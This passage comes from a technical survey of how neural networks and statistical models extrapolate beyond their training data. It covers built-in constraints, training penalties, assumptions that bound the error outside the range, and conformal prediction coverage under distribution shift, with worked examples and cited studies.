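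The choice of inputs can partly determine how well a network extrapolates. In *Polyconvex Physics-Augmented Neural Network Constitutive Models in Principal Stretches* (2025), networks that took the stretches along three perpendicular axes extrapolated better than networks that took standard combinations of those stretches. The advantage was clearest on data generated by a formula that uses the stretches directly, much as the Fourier features helped when the true function was a sine.

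### Limits on the output and its slope

To keep an output between a and b, a developer can pass any network N through a sigmoid:

f(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−N(x))).

With a = 0 and b = 50, a dosing model cannot output a dose above 50 milligrams for any patient. The limit can also depend on the patient. If it is 2 milligrams per kilogram, the model cannot output more than 8 milligrams for a four-kilogram infant.

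Far from the data, the output often approaches one end of the interval, as class probabilities do. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) states that simple output functions of this kind cannot handle complex constraints that link several outputs. Other designs solve a small optimisation problem for each query to move the prediction to the nearest allowed point.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change. The norm of a weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the most it can stretch any input, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The Lipschitz constant L of a ReLU network with m layers therefore satisfies

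L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₘ‖.

Dividing each weight matrix by its norm makes the product of the norms 1. Multiplying the final output by K then guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most K for all inputs.

The product can be much larger than the true constant, so capping it reduces the model's flexibility. In the small network, the weights (1, −1) have norm √2 and the weights (1.5, 1) have norm √3.25, so the product is about 2.55. Rescaling the two units cannot bring it below 2.5. A cap of 2 on the product would therefore exclude this network, even though its steepest slope is only 1.5.

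A Lipschitz limit can also produce monotonicity. If N has one input and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then N(x) + Lx never falls as x increases, because the added slope of L offsets the steepest possible drop in N.

Suppose a developer requires both convexity and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.5. For a model that fits the three points, convexity makes f(3) at least 4. The Lipschitz limit allows a rise of at most 3 between x = 1 and x = 3, so f(3) is also at most 4. Every such model therefore outputs exactly 4, which is 5 below the true value of 9. The error comes from the Lipschitz limit, which x² does not satisfy between x = 1 and x = 3.

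### Symmetries and conserved quantities

Symmetry can make a model accurate at inputs its data never covered. The function x² has the same value at x and −x, and a developer can build this in by feeding |x| instead of x to the small network f. The data covered only [0, 1], but taking the absolute value moves every input in [−1, 0] into that range. As a result, f(|x|) is within 0.0625 of x² on all of [−1, 1], whereas f alone was off by up to 0.25 on [−1, 0]. The symmetry does not help at x = 3, because taking the absolute value leaves that input outside the range of the data.

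A general method is to average a network over all the transformations that should make no difference:

f(x) = (1/n) · [N(P₁x) + … + N(Pₙx)],

where P₁ to Pₙ are the n transformations. One of Wollner and colleagues' rubber models averages over the six orderings of three stretches, and another averages over 24 transformations, so each prediction requires that many evaluations.

A conserved total is also easy to enforce. If a network predicts m quantities N₁ to Nₘ that must add up to a known total T, adding (T − N₁ − … − Nₘ)/m to each makes the sum exact for every input, though the individual values can still be wrong.

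*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) fixes the temperatures at two boundaries in a similar way. For a position x between 0 and 1 and a time t, the model is

T(x, t) = T_L + x(T_R − T_L) + x(1 − x) · N(x, t).

The last term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the two end temperatures are exact at any time, including times later than those in the training data. Between the ends, the formula does not limit N.

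Enforcing more complicated laws can make a model less accurate. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes a test on a distillation process. An unconstrained network had a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on validation data but violated the known equations by 0.24. Building the equations into the network reduced the violation to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the error was 0.11. The unconstrained network may have matched the data so closely while violating the equations because the data don't satisfy them exactly, or because the equations magnify tiny errors.

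### Training penalties

Developers often add a penalty to the training objective instead of changing the model's formula. For a single input, a monotonicity penalty gives the objective

data error + ρ · average of max(0, −f′(xⱼ)),

where f′ is the slope, x₁, x₂ and so on are the points at which the developer checks it, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive only if f is falling at one of those points. The small network rises throughout its training range, so a penalty checked there is zero. Yet it falls from 2 to 1 between x = −2 and x = −1. Training had no reason to correct this, because none of the checked points was below zero.

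Penalties can also fail inside the training range. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) fitted networks to 100 noisy observations of an increasing function on [−1, 1]. They trained 100 networks with a penalty applied at 200 points, then checked 10,000 points and found violations in 98 of the networks, though on average at only 0.6% of the points. The 100 networks that were monotone by construction had no violations and fitted the training data slightly better, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.092.

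Wiedemann and colleagues explain that the penalty has no effect wherever the network already complies, so later training steps can bring violations back. Their remedy is to train a second network, whose outputs cannot be negative, as a target for the slope. They measured no violations in any run, but they tested only 10,000 points in [−1, 1], which does not prove that the property holds for every input.

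Placing penalty points outside the training range would help near those points, but a developer can place only finitely many. A developer can also verify the trained network over a bounded region, as in the previous section. When the property is built into the model, a test mainly checks that the software implements the property correctly. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports no violations on 128,724 ordered pairs for each of its monotone models, while penalties reduced violations without eliminating them.

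### Error outside the range, with and without constraints

In *R&F-Inventory*, Peng, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested several models that predict how many times an advert will appear and how many people it will reach. Neither number should fall when the advertiser accepts a higher price or a longer schedule. The test cases all combined a high price with a long schedule.

| Model | Monotonicity | Average error, appearances | Average error, people | Pairs in wrong order, appearances |
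|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | None | 442,453 | 779 | 61% |
| Hint network | Penalty | 16,227 | 444 | 31% |
| POSNN | Built in | 15,314 | 430 | 0% |
| Smooth min-max network | Built in | 11,841 | 344 | 0% |
| Original min-max network | Built in | 11,979 | 260 | 0% |
| PWL | Penalty | 10,298 | 301 | 0% |

The trees' huge error is weak evidence for the constraint. Random predictions would put about half the pairs in the wrong order, so a rate of 61% suggests a fault other than the lack of a constraint. The comparison also has no unconstrained neural network. Peng and colleagues group PWL with the models that enforce monotonicity, but Sartor and colleagues classify the paper cited for it as a penalty method. If that classification is right, a penalty method gave the lowest error on appearances.

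The models with built-in monotonicity had lower errors than the hint network, so monotonicity may well have helped. But under the stated data-splitting rule, the training set still contained high prices with short schedules and low prices with long ones, so the experiment tests new combinations of price and schedule length more than new extremes of either.

*BEACONS* (Gorard, Hakim and Juno, 2026) tested extrapolation in time. The authors trained networks on a simulation of a moving step up to time 0.33 and used them to predict the solution up to time 1. Their design uses the equation of motion to split the solution into simpler functions, trains a small network on each and composes the results. At the final time, its normalised L² error, which is based on squared differences, was 1.2, compared with 9.0 for an ordinary eight-layer network of the same size. The error in the conserved quantity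 was 1.9 on the paper's scale, compared with 130 for the ordinary network, so conservation was much better but not exact.

They also prove a worst-case error of 0.71 for this design. The true solution is always 0 or 1, so a model that always returned 0.5 would have a smaller worst-case error.

Making a model satisfy a constraint that is true of the target does not always reduce its error. *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing* (2026) proves that making a fitted polynomial monotone tightens an upper bound on its extrapolation error, but notes that the actual error on a given dataset may not decrease.

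### When the built-in property is false

Building in a property that the true function lacks can make a model worse than leaving it unconstrained. *Towards Rapid Constitutive Model Discovery from Multi-Modal Data* (2026) trained networks on data from a simulated material that violates the usual convexity condition, using stretches between 0.8 and 1.2. The network with built-in convexity failed outside that range, especially under strong compression, and fitted one type of deformation poorly even inside it. An unconstrained network extrapolated better than the convex one, and slightly better than a network with a relaxed constraint.

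Koklev reversed the direction of every constraint in the credit models, so that, for example, a higher income could only raise the predicted risk. This lowered the AUC by 8.6% on average and by 21.2% on one dataset, while constraints in the correct directions lowered it by 0.9% on average. A developer would notice such a loss in ordinary testing because the false property conflicts with data inside the training range.

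If a property holds inside the training range and fails only outside it, ordinary testing won't detect the failure. Suppose a drug's benefit rises with the dose throughout a trial of 10 to 50 milligrams but falls at higher doses, where the drug becomes toxic. A monotone model can fit the trial data perfectly, but its formula guarantees that the predicted benefit at 500 milligrams is at least as high as at 50.

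## Assumptions that bound the error outside the training range

Bounding the error |f(x) − g(x)| outside the training range requires an assumption about the true function g, because there are no measurements of g there. The assumptions below are more specific than monotonicity, and most of them give a provable bound on g or on the error. Data from inside the range can refute only some of them.

### A limit on how fast both functions change

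Let x be the query and x₀ an input where someone has measured g. The error at x is the sum of three differences:

f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − g(x₀)] + [g(x₀) − g(x)].

If f and g have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g, then f changes by at most L_f·‖x − x₀‖ between the two inputs, and g by at most L_g·‖x − x₀‖. Therefore

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + (L_f + L_g)·‖x − x₀‖.

The small network's steepest slope is 1.5, so L_f = 1.5. The slope of x² is 2x, so L_g = 6 on [0, 3]. The network is exact at x₀ = 1, which is 2 away from the query x = 3, so the error bound at the query is 0 + (1.5 + 6) × 2 = 15. The actual error there is 5.

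The bound is this loose because g may fall while f rises. A function that falls from 1 with a slope of −6 reaches −11 at x = 3, which is 15 below the network's output of 4, so no smaller bound follows from these premises.

A developer can compute a limit on L_f or build one in, but L_g has to come from knowledge of the world. The training points (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1) have a slope of 1.5 between them, so they rule out any L_g below 1.5. Measuring x² everywhere on [0, 1] would rule out any value below 2. Those measurements would still be consistent with L_g = 2, which wrongly implies that g(3) is at most 5, when it is actually 9.

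In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) calculate how much two functions of the same class can differ at a distance δ from the data if they agree on all of it. Linear functions cannot differ at all, functions with Lipschitz constant L can differ by up to 2Lδ, and monotone functions can differ without limit. For L = 6 and δ = 2, the Lipschitz bound is 24. If the functions must also be increasing, the bound halves to 12, so monotonicity can tighten a bound that another assumption provides.

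Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, use the same three-part argument for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They prove that a network trained on finitely many small graphs can approximate certain algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on graphs of any size. The proof assumes a known limit on the target's Lipschitz constant, and training penalises a network whose own computed limit is higher. The proof also requires every possible input to be close to a training example under a particular measure of distance. A graph with a million points may be close to a training graph in this measure even if it is far larger than any of them. The theorem does not cover inputs that are far from the training data in this measure.

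### A limit on curvature

A limit on how fast the slope changes can give a much tighter bound. By Taylor's theorem, there is a point ξ between 1 and 3 for which

g(3) = g(1) + 2·g′(1) + ½·g″(ξ)·2².

If g(1) = 1, g′(1) = 2 and |g″| ≤ 2, then g(3) = 5 ± 4, so it lies in [1, 9]. The network's output of 4 is therefore off by at most 5. The true value is 9, so the actual error equals this bound.

The slope at 1 need not be a separate assumption here. The second difference of the three training values, divided by the squared spacing, is

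(0 − 2 × 0.25 + 1) / 0.5² = 2,

and it equals a weighted average of g″ over [0, 1]. If g″ never exceeds 2, its average can be 2 only if g″ is 2 throughout. Three noise-free points and the limit |g″| ≤ 2 thus force g to equal x² on all of [0, 1], which gives g′(1) = 2.

The same calculation shows that the data rule out any curvature limit below 2 but not higher ones. With a limit of 20, for example, g(3) could lie anywhere in [−35, 45], even if the slope at 1 were known. If noise causes an error of 0.1 in the slope, both ends of the interval at x = 3 move by 0.2.

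### Derivative limits taken from the data

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* estimates the limits from the data instead of taking them from an expert. It assumes that, in every direction, g's derivative of a chosen order q stays between the lowest and highest values it takes inside the support. The paper proves that g then lies between two bounds computable from its values inside the support. The bounds are equal inside the support and usually differ outside it.

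For x² on [0, 1], the slope runs from 0 to 2. With q = 1, the assumption is that the slope stays in that range everywhere, so g(3) must lie between 1 and 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The true value, 9, is outside this interval. With q = 2, the assumption is that the second derivative, which is 2 throughout [0, 1], is 2 everywhere, so both bounds on g(3) equal 9.

Higher-order bounds are not always safer. Suppose the true function follows x² up to 1 and then rises more slowly, like a smoothed version of h from the first section. The second-order bounds still give 9 at x = 3 with no margin of error, although the true value is close to 4.

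The gap between the bounds, divided by the typical size of the noise, also works as a risk score for a query. Unlike distance to the data, it accounts for which features matter. If g depends only on age, a patient of ordinary age and extreme weight gets a low score. In simulations with half the queries outside the support, the error rose sharply after the safest 50% when the researchers ranked queries by distance to the nearest training point. When they used the score instead, the error stayed low for about 75% of queries, including some outside the support.

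They also tested prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. One dataset relates the mass of a tree's leaves to its crown area, and the other relates the age of abalone, a shellfish, to its measurements. They split each dataset into eight ranges of crown area or shell length and left out one range at a time. Standard intervals contained too few true values in some of the omitted ranges. Intervals widened with first-order bounds avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

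This is encouraging evidence for the assumption on two datasets, but only the lowest and highest of the eight ranges lie beyond the rest of the data. The other six are gaps with data on both sides, where an assumption about slopes is less likely to fail badly.

Data inside the support can never refute this assumption, because its limits are defined as the extremes found there. The paper calls the condition uncheckable. A developer can still test the same kind of assumption by computing the bounds from part of the data and checking them against the rest. On [0, 0.5], the slope of x² runs from 0 to 1, so the first-order bounds put g(1) between 0.25 and 0.75. The measured value is 1, outside those bounds, which is a good reason to distrust the same assumption beyond 1.

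### Noise that reaches past the edge

Noise in the input can carry information about g outside the recorded range. Suppose a trial records each patient's prescribed dose x, but the patient absorbs x + η, where η is between −0.5 and 0.5. The outcome is g(x + η). Even if the prescribed doses stop at 1, some patients absorb up to 1.5, and their outcomes are values of g at doses above 1. Shen and Meinshausen call noise added to the input pre-additive noise. The usual model adds noise to the output, as g(x) + η.

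The dose each patient absorbed is unknown, but it can be inferred from the spread of outcomes. Suppose g(x) = x² and the absorbed dose is the prescribed dose plus noise η. At a prescribed dose of 0.5, the highest outcome is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. The median outcome reaches 1 at a prescribed dose of 1. If the noise is symmetric, the median there is g(1), so the highest outcomes follow the same curve as the medians, shifted by 0.5, and the largest η is 0.5. The highest outcome at a prescribed dose of 1, which is 2.25, must therefore be g(1.5).

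Shen and Meinshausen prove a general version for a single input variable. They assume that g is curved and strictly monotone, that the noise is symmetric and never exceeds η_max, and that the training range has an upper edge but no lower one. With unlimited data, their method then recovers g exactly up to a distance η_max past the edge, so a larger η_max extends the recoverable range. In the dosing example, the method would reach 1.5, well short of the query at 3. A companion theorem covers unbounded noise and has no such limit, but the noise in any finite sample has a largest value.

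Their method, engression, trains a neural network G that takes the input X and a random number ε and produces a possible outcome. For an observed outcome Y, training minimises the average of

|Y − G(X, ε)| − ½·|G(X, ε) − G(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent random numbers. The left-hand term pulls the generated outcomes towards the observed one. On its own it would make them all equal to the median, so the other term rewards spread. A network trained to predict only the average outcome discards the information that the spread contains.

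Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings, and repeated this ten times for each of several network depths. Beyond the training range, ordinary regression networks gave widely scattered predictions. Engression networks followed the data for some distance and then drifted moderately away from them.

The method can go wrong when the noise is in the output rather than the input. Shen and Meinshausen analyse this case for a quadratic target measured at two inputs, and find that the fitted curve approaches the straight line through the two average outcomes. For a target very close to x² and inputs at 0.5 and 1, this line is almost exactly 1.5x − 0.5, which the small network also follows. Input noise produces more spread in the output where g is steeper, so a model with input noise can fit equal spread at both inputs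 only with a constant slope.

Data inside the range can refute the assumption that the noise is in the input. The slope of x² doubles between 0.5 and 1, so small input noise should make the spread of outcomes roughly double too. If the spread stays constant, the noise is not in the input. A doubled spread is weaker evidence for the assumption, because output noise that grows with x can produce the same outcomes inside the range, and such noise carries no information about g outside it.

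### Effects that add up

With several features, an additive assumption can extend predictions to new combinations. It states that

g(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂),

so that the effect of one feature does not depend on the other. Dong and Ma have studied extrapolation under this assumption, as *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* notes. Shen and Meinshausen also credit them with showing that, without further assumptions, two-layer networks can agree perfectly on one distribution and behave very differently on a wider one.

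Suppose a hospital has given some patients drug A alone, some drug B alone and some neither. Write g(1, 0), g(0, 1) and g(0, 0) for their average outcomes. If the effects add up, the outcome for the untested combination is

g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(0, 0).

This identity gives the exact value without requiring a limit on slopes or curvature, but if the drugs interact, it can be wrong by any amount. For example, if g(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, all three measured values are 0, so the formula gives 0, but the true value at (1, 1) is 1.

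The features must also vary separately in the data. If every patient received equal doses of both drugs, the functions 2x₁ and 2x₂ would fit equally well, although they give different predictions for a patient who receives only one drug. The assumption does not determine the effect of a single feature beyond its range in the data. If no patient has received more than 50 milligrams of drug A, g₁ is still unknown at 100 milligrams.

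Whether data can refute additivity depends on which dose combinations they include. Four groups of patients, one for each combination of two doses of A with two doses of B, are enough to test it, because the formula above must hold for any such four. The hospital in the example has only three of the four groups, so its records cannot refute the assumption, no matter how many patients they cover.

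### The shape of extreme values

Extreme value theory extrapolates how often large values occur. Engineers who design flood defences, for example, may need the river level that is exceeded on one day in 10,000 when they have only 1,000 daily readings. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review this approach. For most well-known distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

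P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ is the scale, and γ describes the shape of the tail. If γ is positive, very large values are relatively common. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If γ is negative, the values have an upper limit.

Suppose 5% of the readings exceed 10 metres and σ is 2. Solving the formula for the level exceeded with probability 0.0001 gives

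10 + (2/γ)·(500^γ − 1),

where 500 is 0.05 divided by 0.0001. The answer is about 35 metres for γ = 0.2, 22 metres for γ = 0 and 17 metres for γ = −0.2. Only the 50 readings above the threshold contribute to the estimate of γ, so the uncertainty can be large. Lowering the threshold adds readings but makes the approximation worse.

This example concerns the distribution of one quantity, not the value of g at a new input as in the rest of the section. Engelke and colleagues also discuss models whose inputs are more extreme than any in training. A common assumption is that an input's direction becomes approximately independent of its size far from the centre of the data. Under this assumption, moderately extreme observations show which combinations of features to expect in more extreme ones.

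Engelke and colleagues treat extreme inputs as rare draws from the same distribution as the training data. Their theory may therefore suit a weather model used during a record storm, but it does not cover applying the results of an adult drug trial to infants.

If the assumed shape fits the readings above the threshold badly, we can reject it, but even a good fit can't rule out a change that begins above the highest reading. For example, if the river spills over its banks at 16 metres, its level may rise much more slowly from there, and a record that ends at 15 metres would not show this.

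### Analytic targets and exploding errors

Exact values on an interval determine an analytic function everywhere, but tiny errors in those values can grow enormously outside the interval.

Chebyshev polynomials show how fast. The polynomial T₁₀ has degree 10 and satisfies T₁₀(cos θ) = cos(10θ), so it stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. For x ≥ 1,

T₁₀(x) = (ζ¹⁰ + ζ⁻¹⁰)/2, where ζ = x + √(x² − 1).

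At x = 1.25, ζ is 2 and T₁₀ is about 512. Adding 0.001·T₁₀(x) to an analytic function changes it by at most 0.001 on [−1, 1] but by about 0.51 at x = 1.25. The change is far larger in the running example, where rescaling the training range [0, 1] to [−1, 1] moves the query x = 3 to 5, and the same perturbation there is about 4.5 million.

A limit on the function's size over a wider region prevents much of this growth. If a perturbation 0.001·Tₙ(x) may not exceed 1 anywhere up to x = 2.125, where ζ is 4, then n can be at most 5, and the perturbation at x = 1.25 is at most 0.016.

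Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, turn this idea into a theorem about functions with many or infinitely many input variables. Each variable ranges over [−1, 1] in training, but variable i may range over [−ωᵢ, ωᵢ] in use, with ωᵢ at least 1. The theorem assumes the target is bounded and holomorphic, which means analytic for complex inputs as well. A sequence b₁, b₂, … and a budget ε describe how far these properties extend beyond the training range. When bᵢ is smaller, they extend further in variable i.

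If every variable has the same limit ω, the theorem requires the bᵢ to shrink fast enough and to satisfy

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1)·(b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for noise, the largest error in the wider box falls in proportion to m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of training points and p is between 0 and 1. At ω = 1.25, the error falls as 1/√m if p = 2/3, which requires the sum of the bᵢ to be below ε/3. It falls as 1/m if p = 1/2, but the sum must then be below ε/7. The query in the running example is at ω = 5, where even the slower rate of 1/√m requires the sum to be below ε/97.

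The bound does not depend on how the new inputs are distributed within the box, whereas many earlier bounds grow with the distance between the training and test distributions. Adcock and colleagues also describe a "blessing of high dimensionality". Stable extrapolation is much slower to learn than prediction inside the range when there are few variables. With infinitely many, the error falls only at a rate like 1/√m even inside the range, and moderately extending the box does not slow it further. The box can even be progressively wider in variables that matter progressively less.

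The theorem holds for suitable polynomials and for a family of tanh networks that approximate them. Experiments with more ordinary networks used a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and simulated fluid flow. In these, errors outside the training distribution also fell as the data increased, though more slowly than errors inside it. The bound contains a constant that depends on b, ε, ω and p, so an operator cannot determine how large the error is for a given model from the rate alone.

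No finite set of measurements can refute the claim that a target is analytic, because some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with different inputs, and every polynomial is analytic. Data can refute a more specific claim, such as a limit on the function's size, if a measurement exceeds that limit. The best support for assuming analyticity comes from theory. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations are analytic functions of the equations' parameters. The assumption fails where the real system changes regime suddenly, such as when a valve opens at a certain pressure.

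### Four tests in the natural sciences

Aguilar and colleagues tested whether using domain knowledge to choose features and models improves extrapolation in chemistry, astronomy, biology and histopathology (the study of tissue under a microscope).

| Test | Measure | Plain network, inside | Plain network, outside | With domain knowledge, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction rates at new concentrations | Error | 0.5% | 24.4% | 0.0% |
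| Orbital periods of more distant planets | Error | 6.9% | 79.0% | 3.8% |
| Coding DNA in five new organisms | AUC | 0.745 | 0.459–0.823 | 0.750–0.960 |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | AUC | 0.998 | 0.754 | 0.984 |

In the chemistry test, a simulated reaction follows a formula that contains the product of two concentrations. Linear regression with this product as a feature recovered the formula exactly. A neural network with the same features still had an error of 16.9% outside the training range, so even with the right features, accurate extrapolation required a model that is linear in them.

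The astronomy test used 1,881 planets for training, all orbiting their stars within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 481 planets with larger orbits for testing. By Kepler's third law, a planet's period is proportional to a^1.5 · M^(−0.5), where a is the size of its orbit and M is the mass of its star. A linear fit to the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because astronomers often use the same law to calculate the size of an orbit from the period and the star's mass.

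The DNA test used networks trained on yeast to distinguish DNA that codes for proteins from DNA that does not. The added features reflect the genetic code, in which each group of three letters specifies one amino acid. Adding these features raised the AUC by about 0.25 on average in the new organisms, but also by 0.22 on yeast itself, so most of the benefit came from a better model overall rather than from better extrapolation specifically.

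Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the image test used a physical model of dyes to convert all images to one standard colouring. Simply standardising each image's colour channels worked just as well, with an AUC of 0.987. The gain seems to come from moving the new images back into the training range, which can be done without the dye model.

In all four tests, the researchers had the advantage of knowing a suitable assumption beforehand. A separate experiment on an artificial periodic target shows that a wrong assumption can be hard to notice from the error inside the training range. Fourier features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 inside the range, smaller than the 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency, 0.008 with the correct one, and 0.554 without Fourier features. When four variables interacted, supplying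 the correct features for only some of them was worse than supplying none.

### A few measurements past the edge

When two assumptions fit equally well inside the range, a few measurements just outside it may be enough to choose between them. Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the probability of choosing correctly between two known candidate functions. Take n measurements in a narrow strip past the edge, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and let D be the root-mean-square gap between the candidates at those inputs. The best test is right with probability

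Φ(√n · D / 2σ).

For example, x² and the rival function h differ by 2.5(x − 1) beyond the training range, which ends at x = 1. Four measurements at x = 1.05, 1.1, 1.15 and 1.2, with noise of 0.1, identify the correct function with a probability of about 99.97%.

Their Corollary 3 shows that if the gap between the candidates grows by at least r per unit past the edge, its root-mean-square over a strip of width w is at least r·w/√3. In a strip of width √3·ε/r, the root-mean-square gap is therefore at least ε, the most by which the candidates differ inside the range on the same measure. Detecting a gap of that size still requires enough measurements for the level of noise.

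A developer who cannot collect new data can hold back the outermost part of the existing data, train each candidate on the rest and compare their errors on the held-back part. Aguilar and colleagues validated candidates on a strip just past the training range, using the sine data from the first section, for which cross-validation had sometimes chosen a polynomial. Validation on the strip correctly selected the Fourier features in all 300 runs.

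The method works only if the candidates start to differ close to the edge of the training range. Measurements between 1 and 1.2 cannot distinguish x² from the first section's other rival, x² − 5·ReLU(x − 2), because the two are equal up to x = 2.

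## Coverage guarantees and abstention when inputs shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, requires no assumptions about the true function g, unlike the bounds in the previous section. It measures a model's errors on examples held back from training and uses them to put an interval around each new prediction. The interval has a coverage guarantee, meaning that it contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if new queries come from the same source as the held-back examples.

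### From held-out errors to an interval

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a model f trained on one part of the data. The developer then computes a score for each of n further examples, called calibration examples. The score is usually the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. For a coverage target of 90%, let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. The interval for a new query x is f(x) ± q. For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels instead of an interval.

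With 99 calibration examples, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and it is at most q for 90 of those ranks. This argument requires only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It does not require f to be accurate, because a poor model gets wider intervals.

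Suppose we calibrate the small network on 99 noise-free points of x², spread evenly over [0, 1]. Its errors there are at most 0.0625, and q is about 0.062. At x = 3 the method returns 4 ± 0.062, although the true value is 9. On all of [2, 3] the network's predictions are too low by at least 1.5, so coverage there is zero.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) shows with aircraft engine data that exchangeability can fail even without extrapolation. Each engine contributes many rows. When the calibration rows came from the same engines as the training rows, split conformal intervals with a 95% target covered only 90% of cases from new engines. Coverage was 96% when whole engines were held back for calibration.

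### Weighting the calibration examples

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates such a shift with two groups whose frequencies differ between training and use. The remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples from the group that has become more common.

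The weight w(x) is the density ratio, meaning how densely inputs occur around x in use divided by how densely they occur there in the calibration data. Each calibration score gets the share

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The numerator of the query's own share is w(x). The query's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. It then adds up the shares in order from the lowest score to the highest and sets q to the first score at which the total reaches 90%.

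In an example with 99 calibration points, each of weight 1, a query of weight 1 makes q the 90th smallest score, as before. If the query's weight is 5, the total weight is 104, 90% of that is 93.6, and q is the 94th smallest score. At a weight of 11, the calibration points make up exactly 99/110 = 90% of the total, so q is the largest calibration score. Above 11, they make up less than 90%, so no finite score is enough and the interval is the whole number line.

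More calibration data raises this limit. With 9,999 points of weight 1, the interval stays finite up to a ratio of 1,111. But outside the support, the calibration density is zero and the ratio is unbounded, so no number of points can keep the interval finite. An infinite interval still satisfies the coverage guarantee, because it always contains the true value, but it gives no information about that value. This is the correct result, since the data alone do not limit g there.

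Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. In each of 5,000 random splits, they resampled the test points to make some inputs more common. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the original test points but only 82.2% of the resampled ones, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% of the resampled points. Resampling can only repeat inputs already in the data, so the experiment supports the theory for overlapping inputs but does not test extrapolation.

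In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from queries, because the odds it assigns are proportional to the ratio. In the aerofoil test, this gave 91.0% coverage. One of the classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1, which implied an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. The cap was harmless in this test because the true ratio was finite. Outside the support, the cap could replace an infinite interval with a finite one that has no guarantee.

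### Bounds that add a distance

Other results bound the average error in use. Adcock and colleagues describe the usual form, which holds up to constant factors:

error in use ≤ error in training + distance between the two distributions.

Pairing each query with a training input and averaging the previous section's Lipschitz bound over all pairs gives a simple case:

average error in use ≤ average error in training + (L_f + L_g) · D,

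where D is the average distance under the pairing that makes it smallest. This is a form of the Wasserstein distance.

If the small network's training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the queries are uniform on [0, 3], the best pairing matches each x with 3x, so D = 1. The average error in training is 0.04 and L_f + L_g is 7.5, so the bound is about 7.5. The actual average error is 1.2. The bound is too loose to show that the network is better than a model that always returns 0, which would have an average error of 3.

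More training data can reduce the training error but not the distance between the training and test distributions, which also grows with the number of features. Adcock and colleagues consider a cube with sides from 0 to 1 and a wider one with sides from 0 to 1 + δ. In d dimensions, the distance between uniform distributions on the two cubes is on the order of δ√d. Ignoring a constant factor, for δ = 0.1 this is about 1 with 100 features and about 10 with 10,000. The bound is useful only when δ is small.

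Similar bounds exist for coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites a result that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration scores and the distribution of scores in use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The small network's scores on [0, 1] do not overlap with its scores on [2, 3], so the distance is 1. The bound therefore lowers the 90% coverage guarantee to 90% − 100% = −10%, which is vacuous.

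In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive a lower bound on coverage from a classifier's training loss and a Wasserstein distance. They also recalibrate on new inputs, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on three image datasets but made the prediction sets larger.

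### Coverage measured under real shifts

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. In the hardest test, five datasets required extrapolation to concrete older than any in training, buildings with more glazing, a power plant in the hottest quarter of its hours, and yachts and naval ships at higher speeds. In the other two, the inputs overlapped with the training data but their relation to the outcome changed, in one because engines developed a new type of fault and in the other because a pollution sensor entered its first winter.

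| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, overlapping shift | Coverage, hardest test | Interval width, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with a predicted spread | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
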